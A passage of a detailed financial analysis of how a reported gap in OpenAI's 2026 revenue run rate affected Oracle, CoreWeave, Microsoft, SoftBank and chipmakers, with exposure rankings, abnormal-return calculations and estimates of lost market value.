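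Damodaran thought the important question was how much real revenue the two companies would need to cover their spending, and that the argument over run rates missed it. Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at the US financial firm Janney Montgomery Scott, was more concerned about the secrecy. He said that investing becomes very difficult when so important a company is partly a black box, and that any uncertainty about OpenAI or Anthropic adds to doubts already in the market. An investor who trusts a company's figures less can reasonably pay less for shares that depend on that company, even if the corrected figure turns out to be healthy.

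## How OpenAI's revenue reaches listed companies

OpenAI's revenue affects listed companies in four ways. OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing under long contracts. Those companies buy chips from Nvidia and other chipmakers to fulfil the contracts. Some listed companies own part of OpenAI, so their stakes lose value if OpenAI does. Investors also use OpenAI's growth to estimate total spending on AI, which affects companies that have never sold anything to OpenAI.

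### Computing contracts

Oracle has the largest OpenAI contract relative to its size. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. Oracle's filings give the sizes of contracts but don't name the customers, as capefearadvisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* explains. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed a single contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in June 2027. Press reports named OpenAI as the customer for that contract too. The $300 billion contract averages about $60 billion a year, so either the payments start low and rise, or the companies enlarged the deal that summer.

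Oracle's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Oracle has not yet earned, was $664 billion in its last results before the fall, published in September 2026. If the whole $300 billion was still outstanding, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. The same amount would have been 54% of the $553 billion backlog that Oracle reported two quarters earlier, but OpenAI's share fell as other customers signed contracts. Contract payments of $60 billion a year would equal two-thirds of the roughly $90 billion in total revenue that Oracle expected for fiscal 2027.

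Oracle has to build the data centres before it can charge for them, and its own cash doesn't cover the cost. In the fiscal year to May 2026, its operations brought in $32 billion in cash, but its spending on equipment and buildings exceeded that by $23.7 billion. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity that year and planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle had completed a $20 billion share sale by September and spent $28.45 billion on capital projects in a single quarter. Customers' advance payments covered about $10.5 billion of that spending.

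CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, has a smaller contract with OpenAI but much weaker finances. The two companies signed their first contract in March 2025 and enlarged it twice, to a total of up to $22.4 billion that September. CoreWeave's second-quarter filing, the latest available on October 8, showed a backlog of about $104 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026). Unless OpenAI has ordered more since September 2025, it accounted for at most 22% of that backlog, and less if CoreWeave had already delivered part of the order.

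CoreWeave has long depended on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. If Microsoft uses some of the computing capacity it buys from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave's exposure to OpenAI extends beyond their direct contract.

CoreWeave also has little room for a missed payment. In the second quarter its net interest cost was $640 million, about a quarter of its $2.575 billion revenue. For 2026 it expected revenue of about $13 billion and capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). In November it ruled out new unsecured debt (loans not backed by a particular asset) for now. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) called it "a structurally challenged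 business", even though its revenue had grown 168% in a year.

Microsoft earns more from OpenAI than CoreWeave does, but depends far less on that revenue. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about 7% of its total. This came from Azure computing and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, although the relationship has become less exclusive, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

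In January 2026 Microsoft said OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog. Figures in *Microsoft*, by the investment newsletter techstock01, allow a rough estimate for June. The backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, which implies a total of about $368 billion a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, it had grown only 25%. If OpenAI had no contracts in the earlier total, other customers' contracts had grown to about $461 billion, leaving $217 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had contracts then, its share in June was higher. The share was probably between a third and 45%.

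Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI more than the company as a whole does. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes a Bloomberg calculation that OpenAI probably accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June. Bloomberg assumed those sales kept growing at the 123% annual rate Microsoft had reported for March, which would put them at about $34 billion for the year. OpenAI's share would be lower if growth sped up and higher if it slowed.

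### Whether OpenAI can pay

Spread evenly over five years, the Oracle contract costs OpenAI $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month. That is 120% of OpenAI's revenue at a $50 billion annual run rate and 86% at a $70 billion run rate, before any other expenses.

OpenAI already has another large bill, from Microsoft. Microsoft recorded $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September, nearly as much as the $10.5 billion or so that OpenAI probably earned from all its customers. If about $2 billion of the $10 billion was Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, the other $8 billion or so paid for computing and other services, at a pace of $32 billion a year.

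The table adds the Oracle payments to those costs, in billions of dollars a year. It assumes that Microsoft's 20% share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue and has not reached its cap.

| | $50 billion run rate | $70 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at that rate | 50 | 70 |
| Oracle, average payment | −60 | −60 |
| Microsoft's 20% share of revenue | −10 | −14 |
| Microsoft's other charges, at the July–September pace | −32 | −32 |
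| Shortfall | −52 | −36 |

The higher run rate reduces the shortfall by $16 billion, but most of the shortfall remains. The real benefit is smaller, because OpenAI could not have spent the part of the extra $20 billion that Microsoft kept.

The example compares a bill that mostly falls due from 2027 with revenue from September 2026, so it understates how much of the bill a fast-growing company could cover. To cover all three costs, OpenAI would need a run rate of about $115 billion. If it grew 20% a quarter, much slower than in the third quarter of 2026, it would pass that level by the end of 2027 starting from $50 billion, or by the middle of 2027 starting from $70 billion. The $20 billion difference would therefore delay OpenAI by about half a year, which would be much less harmful to Oracle than a lasting slowdown in growth.

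Fortune put OpenAI's planned computing spending at up to $600 billion by 2030, which averages $120 billion a year if the total covers 2026 to 2030. At that rate, even a revenue run rate of $115 billion would leave nothing for staff, research or its other suppliers, so OpenAI has to keep raising money whichever run rate is right. The round of $30 billion or more that it was negotiating in October would pay for about six months of the Oracle contract.

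OpenAI also can't spend all the revenue in its run rate on computing, because it has to pay wages, taxes and other bills from the same money. Cash can also arrive or leave at a different time from when it is counted. When a customer pays for a year in advance, OpenAI gets the cash immediately but counts the revenue month by month. OpenAI can also delay its own payments. At the end of June it owed Microsoft $6 billion, about three months of Microsoft's average revenue from OpenAI that year.

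### What a contract protects

Suppliers can reasonably answer these worries by pointing to OpenAI's binding contracts. Large computing contracts usually require the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Data centre capacity is also scarce, so if OpenAI gave some up, Oracle could offer it to Anthropic, Meta or another buyer. Oracle said in September that demand for AI computing was still growing faster than supply, and it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter.

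The backlogs support the claim about demand. CoreWeave's rose from about $104 billion to $132.5 billion in one quarter. According to techstock01, all of Microsoft's backlog growth between March and June came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced models. Customers are also paying earlier. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) says that CoreWeave expects $9 billion of prepayments. The article argues that demand for computing "is not in question" and that the uncertainty is over who pays for construction.

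A contract protects Oracle well if OpenAI can pay but would prefer not to. OpenAI can't leave just because another supplier has become cheaper or it ordered more capacity than it needs. Oracle can also show the contract to lenders when it borrows.

If OpenAI runs short of money, the contract protects Oracle much less. The most likely outcome is a renegotiation in which Oracle accepts smaller or later payments to keep OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI has already revised its agreement with Microsoft more than once, when it could still raise money easily. In a US bankruptcy, a company can reject a contract it has not finished carrying out. The supplier can then claim damages, but unless it holds some form of security, it shares what is left with the other unsecured creditors. The supplier also still owes whatever it borrowed to build the data centre.

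Backlog figures don't show this risk. Under US accounting rules, a company includes a contract only if it will probably collect the money, but it then counts the contract in full. A dollar OpenAI has promised to pay in 2031 therefore adds as much to Oracle's backlog as a dollar a profitable bank will pay next month.

Prepayment gives better protection, because the supplier already has the money. Oracle's backlog grew by $114 billion between December 2025 and May 2026, and the company said that most of the growth came from contracts under which customers either paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract earlier, so Oracle's statement doesn't show that OpenAI accepted similar terms. OpenAI would need investors' money to pay in advance, so prepayment would pass the risk from Oracle's shareholders to OpenAI's.

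If OpenAI failed to pay, Oracle's ability to resell the capacity would depend on the reason. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more data centres and might take over the ones OpenAI had left. If people had stopped paying for AI, OpenAI's rivals would be cutting back at the same time, and Oracle would have to rent out ageing chips at low prices. The suppliers' argument is therefore strong only when the bad news is about OpenAI alone, rather than about demand for AI.

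### Chip orders

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia's chips from Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which buy and install them and charge OpenAI over several years. Nvidia therefore collects its money near the start, while the cloud companies wait for OpenAI to pay. If OpenAI later ran out of money, Nvidia would keep what it had earned on chips already delivered, and Oracle would be left with the chips and the debt.

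Nvidia could still lose future orders, which could be very large. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that a data centre using one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. A month earlier, OpenAI and Oracle had announced plans for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. By Huang's estimate, that capacity would bring Nvidia close to $160 billion over several years if Oracle used only Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's total revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026 was about $216 billion.

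Nvidia would not lose the whole amount if OpenAI cut its plans, because Oracle has already ordered many of these chips and other customers would probably take some of the rest. Investors have to guess how much of Nvidia's revenue ultimately depends on OpenAI, because Nvidia doesn't publish that figure.

AMD and Broadcom have more direct deals. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each as the companies met certain targets. Later that month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a deal for ten gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. The companies gave the size of these deals in gigawatts, not dollars, so they are hard to compare with Oracle's contract. AMD's shareholders have a particular reason to follow OpenAI's growth, because they expected large sales in return for giving up part of the company.

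### Ownership stakes

Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, according to its annual report for the year to June 2026. The often-quoted 27% is an older figure, given in Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's filing for December 2025. OpenAI has since issued new shares to other investors, which reduced Microsoft's percentage. Both figures are "as-converted", meaning they count investments that can turn into ordinary shares as if they already had.

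At the $852 billion valuation from March, a 25% stake would be worth about $213 billion. Microsoft's accounts list OpenAI and all other investments under the same accounting method at only $12 billion in total, because this method doesn't follow the price that new investors pay. OpenAI added just $207 million to Microsoft's net income of $36.6 billion in the September quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. A lower valuation for OpenAI would make the stake worth less to Microsoft's shareholders, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the profit Microsoft reports.

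SoftBank, a Japanese investment company listed in Tokyo, is much more exposed through its stake. In February 2026, it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it said would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its ownership to about 13%. At the March valuation, that stake would be worth about $111 billion. SoftBank borrowed heavily to pay for it, including through a $40 billion bridge loan arranged in March. Its reported profit includes changes in the estimated value of its OpenAI shares, so a lower valuation would quickly appear in its results.

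Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in the same round, which would buy about 3.5% of OpenAI at the March valuation. This was much less than the investment of up to $100 billion that the two companies had proposed in September 2025. Nvidia could afford to lose the whole amount, but if OpenAI struggled, Nvidia could lose money on its OpenAI shares and lose chip orders at the same time.

A lower run rate could reduce the value of these owners' stakes. A $1.4 trillion valuation is 20 times a run rate of $70 billion. If investors applied the same multiple to a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion. The $400 billion difference would reduce the value of a 13% stake by $52 billion and of a 25% stake by $100 billion.

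The actual effect should have been much smaller, because OpenAI had already given the $50 billion figure to the investors negotiating its valuation. The report could reduce what shareholders in Microsoft and SoftBank thought those companies' stakes in OpenAI were worth, but it gave the investors in the negotiations little new information.

### A sign of demand for AI

Applied Optoelectronics and Micron can lose value after bad news about OpenAI even if OpenAI owes them nothing. Investors who lower their estimates for OpenAI may also lower their estimates for its rivals, and then for all their suppliers.

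A small change in expected demand can have a large effect on equipment makers, because their orders depend on how fast capacity is growing. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing capacity and expects to need 170 next year, so it plans to order 70. If it then decides 150 will be enough, it will order only 50. The expected need has fallen by 12%, but orders have fallen by 29%. This could explain why shares in a company with no OpenAI contract might fall further than shares in one with a large contract and several other businesses.

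This effect is the hardest to measure because it depends on what investors believe rather than on a number in a filing. It should have been modest on October 8 for anyone who understood the accounting, since the correction lowered the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by only about a tenth.

### Ranking by direct exposure

The ranking below compares the companies by how much they would lose, relative to their size, if OpenAI could not pay its bills or its valuation fell sharply. It counts only their contracts with OpenAI and stakes in it, not the effect on general demand for AI.

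| Rank | Company | Direct link to OpenAI | Importance to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oracle | Contract for about $300 billion over five years | About 45% of backlog, with much of the construction paid for by borrowing |
| 2 | SoftBank | Stake of about 13% | One of its largest assets, bought partly with borrowed money |
| 3 | CoreWeave | Contracts for up to $22.4 billion | At most 22% of backlog, but interest takes a quarter of revenue |
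| 4 | Microsoft | Stake of about 25%, Azure contracts and a share of revenue | A third or more of backlog, but about 7% of annual revenue |
| 5 | Nvidia | Investment of $30 billion, with most chip sales through cloud companies | Small compared with its sales to other customers |

The order of the top three is debatable. SoftBank could come first, because its stake in OpenAI would lose value as soon as investors became less optimistic, while Oracle loses money only if OpenAI pays less than it promised. CoreWeave could also rank higher, because its debts make it less able to survive the same problem. Microsoft and Nvidia clearly belong below all three, because they have large dealings with OpenAI but earn enough profit from other customers to absorb a heavy loss.

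If investors sold on October 8 because they doubted OpenAI's ability to pay, Oracle should have fallen much more than Microsoft and Nvidia, relative to how much each share normally moves. SoftBank should also have fallen on October 9, the first Tokyo trading day after the report. Makers of memory chips and optical parts don't appear in the ranking, so any unusually large falls in their shares would need another explanation.

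## How much of the fall the report explains

The report about OpenAI's revenue probably caused most of the fall in technology shares on October 8, perhaps 65% to 85% of the Nasdaq-100's loss. Oil, bond yields and other company news explain much less. But three large chipmakers lost about $287 billion of market value, more than twice what chipmakers would plausibly lose even if OpenAI's yearly revenue had really been $20 billion below the earlier figure.

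### What else moved prices

The biggest competing news was the jump in oil prices. Brent rose 4.07% on the reports about Iran, and US crude rose 3.64% to $91.49 a barrel. But Kiplinger notes that US crude was still more than 13% below its mid-September peak and up only about 1% so far in October. Thursday's jump therefore took the price back to roughly where it had been at the end of September, and the share indexes had still set records the week after that.

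The 30-year Treasury yield reached a new peak during trading on October 8, then closed 0.059 percentage points lower. Yields fell after that day's bond auction. Auction results normally come out shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, around the time technology shares were falling.

Lower yields should have helped AI shares. If a company's profits lie 20 years ahead on average, a drop of 0.05 percentage points in the interest rate raises the value of its shares by about 1%. Yields may have fallen because some investors sold AI shares and bought bonds, but that would make the drop in yields a result of the fall in shares, not a cause.

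Samsung's results are a better candidate, because Samsung competes with Micron in memory chips. Investors found the results too weak, and the main South Korean index lost 2%, according to headlines on the Austrian business site trend.at. The site's *US-Börsen schließen überwiegend tiefer, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026) describes the New York session. But the Korean market closes hours before New York opens, so American investors could react to Samsung's results from the first minute of trading, when losses were still small.

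Oracle also had its own problems. Wallstreetcn, which published 鲍's article, had reported that a giant Oracle data centre might be stranded for lack of power. That story appeared on Tuesday evening in New York (the morning of October 7 in Beijing), so shareholders had all of Wednesday to respond. In September the same site had covered delays at another Oracle data centre and weak demand for an $18 billion loan. These worries may have made Oracle's shareholders quicker to sell on Thursday, but none was new that afternoon.

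### Prices before and after the story

US indexes opened slightly lower. At about 2 p.m. in New York, two hours before the close, a Greek market report, THE PAPER's *Wall Street*, put the Nasdaq's loss at 1.5% and named the Financial Times story as a cause. By then the story was out and most of the fall had happened. According to trend.at, the Nasdaq-100 fell by as much as 2% after the story, then recovered some of the loss and closed 1.39% lower.

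The share of the Nasdaq-100's loss that came after the story depends on where the index stood just before it. If the slight early losses were 0.2% to 0.5%, the index fell another 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points by the close, or about 65% to 85% of the day's loss. The share would be smaller if the index had fallen further during the morning as oil rose.

The OpenAI report may also have pushed shares down by more than the closing prices show, because President Trump's post about Iran should have lifted them that same afternoon.

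It is hard to tell what caused the partial recovery. Investors may have overreacted and then reconsidered, but easing oil prices could also have caused it. The Axios article on the accounting came out too late to explain much of the recovery.

### Sectors

Six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose on October 8. Energy companies gained 2.92%, as one would expect when oil prices jump, and consumer staples (makers of food and household goods) gained 2.12%. Technology fell 1.78%, and the next worst sector, consumer discretionary, fell only 0.47%, according to Xinhua.

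Technology's losses were enough to account for the whole fall in the S&P 500. If the sector made up 35% of the index, it lowered the index by 0.62 percentage points. The index fell only 0.47%, so the other ten sectors together must have risen by about 0.2%. They would have fallen only if technology's weight were below 26%, and it has been well above that in recent years.

A general scare over oil and interest rates should have hurt retailers and restaurants, whose customers have less to spend when fuel is expensive, and companies that depend on people borrowing. Instead, Home Depot, which does well when people can afford to buy and renovate houses, rose 3.4%. Some other gains had causes unrelated to AI or oil. PepsiCo rose 3.7% after its quarterly results, which helped consumer staples, and Chipotle rose more than 6% on news of a possible takeover.

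The sector figures show that the problem was in technology, but not which technology news caused it. Samsung's results would also have lowered technology shares without affecting PepsiCo. The timing is the evidence against those results being the main cause.

### Companies

The companies with the closest ties to OpenAI fell in roughly the order expected if their dependence on it drove the losses. Oracle, the most exposed relative to its size, lost 5.5%, nearly twice Nvidia's loss. CoreWeave, which has heavy debts, lost 7.9%. Kiplinger, Xinhua and trend.at did not list Microsoft, which gets a much smaller share of its revenue from OpenAI, among the notable fallers.

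But companies with weaker ties to OpenAI fell about as far. Iren lost 7.8% and Nebius more than 7%, almost the same as CoreWeave, though the largest contracts that Iren and Nebius announced in 2025 were with Microsoft. Intel lost 5.3%, about as much as Oracle. Investors seem to have sold shares in chipmakers and AI computing providers without looking closely at who these companies' customers were.

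Shares in the chip designer Arm fell more than 6%, according to 东方财富网's *深夜全线跳水！OpenAI重大利空！* (2026). Arm may be a special case because SoftBank owns most of its shares and has borrowed against them. A threat to SoftBank's investment in OpenAI could therefore worry Arm's other shareholders too.

Optical suppliers fell more than Oracle partly because their shares are more volatile. If Applied Optoelectronics normally moves by 6% in a day and Oracle by 2.5%, their falls of 14.1% and 5.5% were 2.4 and 2.2 times their ordinary moves, and so about equally unusual. Oracle also has a large database business that would continue if AI spending slowed, while a small maker of data-centre parts has little other business.

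Alphabet and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so their shares should have risen if investors had concluded that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic. Alphabet had been up earlier in the day but closed 0.6% lower. Amazon doesn't appear on the lists of notable fallers, and the consumer discretionary sector, of which it is the largest member, fell little. Anthropic's two backers therefore held up much better than the chipmakers, but Alphabet at least did not gain from the news about OpenAI. Both companies also earn most of their money outside AI, which would have limited their losses whatever investors thought about Anthropic.

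Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, rose 2% after Goldman Sachs upgraded it. Even that afternoon, investors were evidently willing to buy an AI company on good news.

Some of the selling was probably profit-taking. Broadcom had gained 9.57% between October 2 and October 7, according to 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*, and Nvidia had risen for five trading days in a row up to October 6. After losing 4.35% on Thursday, Broadcom was still almost 5% above its October 2 level, so investors who had bought then could sell in response to the report and still make a profit.

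Other reports could also have made the chipmakers more sensitive to OpenAI than their order books suggest. Broadcom was reported to be in early talks to borrow $50 billion to help OpenAI pay for custom chips, and Nvidia was reported to be considering guarantees for $250 billion of data-centre financing. A chipmaker is normally paid early, but if it lends to a customer or guarantees the customer's debts, it carries the risk for years.

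### Abnormal returns

Economists usually separate a company's own news from the general market by calculating an abnormal return. The formula is

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

where R is the share's return, Rm is the market's return and α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, which is close enough to zero to ignore for a single day. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%.

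If Nvidia has a beta of 1.8 against the S&P 500 and Oracle a beta of 1.5, the index's 0.47% fall would account for a loss of 0.85% in Nvidia and 0.71% in Oracle. Nvidia actually lost 2.94%, so its abnormal return was −2.1%. Oracle's was −4.8%.

The answer depends on which index represents the market, so the table repeats the calculation with two alternatives. One is the S&P 500 without technology, using its estimated gain of 0.2% and the same betas. The other is the Nasdaq Composite, using assumed betas of 1.4 for Nvidia and 1.2 for Oracle. These betas are lower because the Composite is more volatile.

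| Market used for comparison | Its move | Nvidia's abnormal return | Oracle's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 without technology | +0.2% | −3.3% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −0.47% | −2.1% | −4.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −1.2% | −4.0% |

Nvidia's abnormal return shrinks by almost two-thirds from the top row to the bottom. Measured against the chip index, which fell about 3.4%, and with a beta of 1, it would be about +0.5%, because Nvidia fell slightly less than chipmakers as a whole.

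An index full of AI shares is a poor comparison because the OpenAI story moved the index too. Suppose the story lowers every AI share by 4%, nothing else happens, and AI shares make up half the index. The index falls 2%, so the formula gives an AI share with a beta of 1 an abnormal return of −2%, although the real effect was −4%. If AI shares have a weight of w in the index, the abnormal return is only (1 − w) of the effect. The S&P 500 without technology avoids most of this problem, but oil companies' gains raised it that day, so using it probably overstates the abnormal returns a little.

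Share prices also move a good deal for no obvious reason. If company-specific moves of 2% are ordinary for Nvidia, its abnormal return of −2.1% is unremarkable. Oracle's ordinary moves are perhaps 2.5%, so its abnormal return of −4.8% is unusual but not extraordinary. Oracle's fall is therefore better evidence than Nvidia's that the story mattered, even though Oracle's shareholders had other worries.

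Chip shares rise and fall together, so counting more falling chipmakers adds limited evidence about the cause. Separating the effect of the OpenAI report from that of Samsung's results or the Iran news would require minute-by-minute prices around each announcement, or many days with similar news about OpenAI and different news about everything else. One day's closing prices also can't show whether the loss lasted.

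### Market value lost

A company's loss in dollars is its market value at the previous close multiplied by its percentage fall. 郑 gives closing values of $5.55 trillion for Nvidia and $1.01 trillion for AMD. Dividing each by one minus the percentage fall gives the value at the previous close. For Broadcom, 郑 gives a loss of more than $78 billion, which implies a value of about $1.79 trillion at the previous close.

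| Company | Value before the fall | Fall | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.72 trillion | 2.94% | $168 billion |
| Broadcom | $1.79 trillion | 4.35% | $78 billion |
| AMD | $1.05 trillion | 3.9% | $41 billion |
| Total | $8.56 trillion | 3.4% | $287 billion |

Oracle would add $5.5 billion to the total loss for every $100 billion it had been worth. CoreWeave and the optical suppliers would add much less than their steep percentage falls suggest, because their market values are small.

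The three chipmakers' loss is about 14 times the $20 billion revision to OpenAI's run rate. But the $20 billion is one year's revenue, while a share price reflects all the profit investors expect a company to make in the future. A small, lasting change in expected profit can therefore justify a large change in value. The loss was also only 3.4% of the companies' earlier value. Nvidia had lost a similar amount, more than $170 billion, in one day in mid-September, when talk of slowing down AI development lowered chip shares.

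### What suppliers would lose from a real shortfall

A better comparison is with the profit suppliers would lose if OpenAI really had $20 billion a year less to spend. The estimate below assumes that OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue to Microsoft and would have spent the rest on computing. It also assumes that chipmakers receive 60% of what cloud companies charge. The 60% figure is generous, though in line with Jensen Huang's estimate of Nvidia's share of the cost of a data centre.

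| Who loses | Revenue lost per year | Assumed profit margin | Profit lost before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from its share of OpenAI's revenue | $4 billion | 100% | $4 billion |
| Cloud companies, from computing | $16 billion | 20% | $3.2 billion |
| Chipmakers, from orders by the cloud companies | $9.6 billion | 60% | $5.8 billion |

Suppliers' lost profit would total about $13 billion a year, or $10.4 billion after tax at 20%. If investors value each dollar of yearly profit at $25, suppliers should lose about $260 billion of market value. Chipmakers' part of that is $115 billion, but Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD lost $287 billion. Even at $40 per dollar of profit, chipmakers' part would be only about $184 billion.

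Most of the assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that the shortfall lasts forever, that OpenAI's contracts don't require it to keep paying, and that nobody else would buy the chips. If other customers bought half of them, chipmakers would lose less than $60 billion of value. If the shortfall lasted only five years, they would lose about $23 billion of profit in total.

Growth could push the estimate the other way, since a company that starts smaller may stay smaller as the industry expands. Suppose OpenAI spent 29% less than planned through 2030, the same percentage by which $50 billion falls short of $70 billion. Fortune put OpenAI's planned computing spending at up to $600 billion, so the cut would be about $171 billion, and chipmakers would lose roughly $50 billion in after-tax profit. Most of the lost profit would have to come after 2030 for the total to reach $287 billion.

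Lost business from OpenAI alone therefore doesn't justify the fall in chipmakers' stocks, even for investors who mistakenly believed that $20 billion of revenue had vanished. Investors must also have lowered their expectations for other AI customers, demanded a lower price because they trusted the numbers less, or sold for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. A cut of only about 3% in the profit they expected from chipmakers in every future year would be enough to justify the fall.

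### OpenAI's own valuation

OpenAI has no share price, but its fundraising shows what investors who had seen its accounts were willing to pay. On October 1, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) compared the proposed valuation with revenue of nearly $70 billion. That implied a revenue multiple, the valuation divided by the run rate, of about 20. With the $50 billion figure, the multiple was 28.

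| Valuation | Run rate | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion, March 2026 | about $25 billion in the spring | 34 |
| $1.4 trillion, proposed in September | $70 billion, as first reported | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion, proposed in September | $50 billion, from OpenAI | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion, November | $50 billion at the end of September | 25 |
| $1.25 trillion, November | $70 billion, forecast for the end of 2026 | 18 |

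A multiple of 28 was high but lower than in March. It would drop to 20 if OpenAI met its forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. Adding the $30 billion of new money to the $1.4 trillion would raise the multiples by only about half a point.

Between October 8 and the end of the month, OpenAI cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion as some investors reduced their commitments during the wider sell-off in AI shares, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) reported that investors had wired about $11 billion by November 6 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with the rest due in the following weeks. Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gave the same amount and valuation.

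The round had still not fully closed in early December. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), which also relays the Financial Times, attributes the lower target and valuation to limited investor demand.

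24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure on November 12 that was $4 billion higher. The difference may have been money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

OpenAI's valuation fell by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If investors had believed in September that they were paying 20 times revenue, and had insisted on the same multiple after learning of the $50 billion figure, it would have fallen by 29%, to $1 trillion. The smaller cut makes sense if they already knew OpenAI's own figure when they discussed the higher price. In that case they learned nothing new about revenue in October, but listed AI shares fell that month, which gave them a reason to be more cautious and cheaper alternatives to buy.

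## How stocks reacted to other news about OpenAI's revenue

If AI share prices depend on OpenAI's growth, they should fall when its revenue disappoints and rise when it beats expectations. Important news about its revenue came out on at least four other days in 2026. Oracle's shares fell on the bad news in April and rose on the good news in September, by amounts close to their loss on October 8. Chipmakers' shares also fell on bad news but hardly moved on good news. Most of the autumn's biggest falls came on days when investors were worried about something other than OpenAI's revenue.

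### April 28: missed targets

On the evening of April 27, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several of its own targets. According to Sherwood News' *Technology stocks suffer after WSJ reports that OpenAI has missed key revenue*, these included a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, ChatGPT's revenue for that year, and revenue for several months of 2026. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had also told other executives she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly.

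Tokyo traded first. SoftBank fell 9.9% there, according to Durán, in *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*.

The reported size of the fall in New York depends on when each reporter checked the prices. Oracle was down 5.5% at 6:45 a.m., before the exchanges opened, but only 3.4% in the early afternoon. CoreWeave's loss shrank from 5.4% to 2.8% over the same hours. The best source for how the day ended is Star-Telegram's *One OpenAI report just gut-punched the entire AI trade*, which appeared about an hour and a half after the close, though some of its prices may be from earlier in the day. It gives losses of more than 4% for Oracle, 3.5% for CoreWeave, 3.3% for Nvidia, 5.5% for AMD and 7.4% for Arm. The Nasdaq Composite was still down more than 1% about half an hour before the close, according to Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says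 tech analyst Gene Munster*. Roytburg also reports a 7% loss for CoreWeave, which doesn't match the other reports and may be based on an early price.

As in October, the losses didn't closely follow companies' ties to OpenAI. AMD and Arm fell further than CoreWeave, which depends on OpenAI for a substantial part of its backlog. Before the market opened, Nvidia was the weakest of the Magnificent Seven, a group of large technology companies. Microsoft, which is also in the group, was doing better despite its large stake in OpenAI.

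OpenAI called the Journal's article "prime clickbait" and said its businesses were "firing on all cylinders". Friar and chief executive Sam Altman said it was "ridiculous" to suggest they disagreed about spending on computing. Durán quotes no revenue figure from either reply.

Some investors thought the article contained little news. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, called it "largely a rehash of what we already knew". Munster said it was unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary forecasts or more ambitious targets. He also said OpenAI's computing contracts depend on its growth rate. If so, slower growth would be less dangerous for OpenAI, but its suppliers would sell less.

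The April news was worse than the October news. In April, OpenAI had earned less than it planned and its finance chief doubted that it could pay its bills, while much of the gap reported in October came from accounting. Yet the Nasdaq fell by roughly the same amount both times. Investors may have known more of the bad news beforehand in April, or they may have been quicker to sell in October because bond yields were high. The second explanation fits the view that the market was fragile.

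The April loss didn't last. The index had been close to a record before the Journal's article, and it set new records in October.

### September 29: the $70 billion figure

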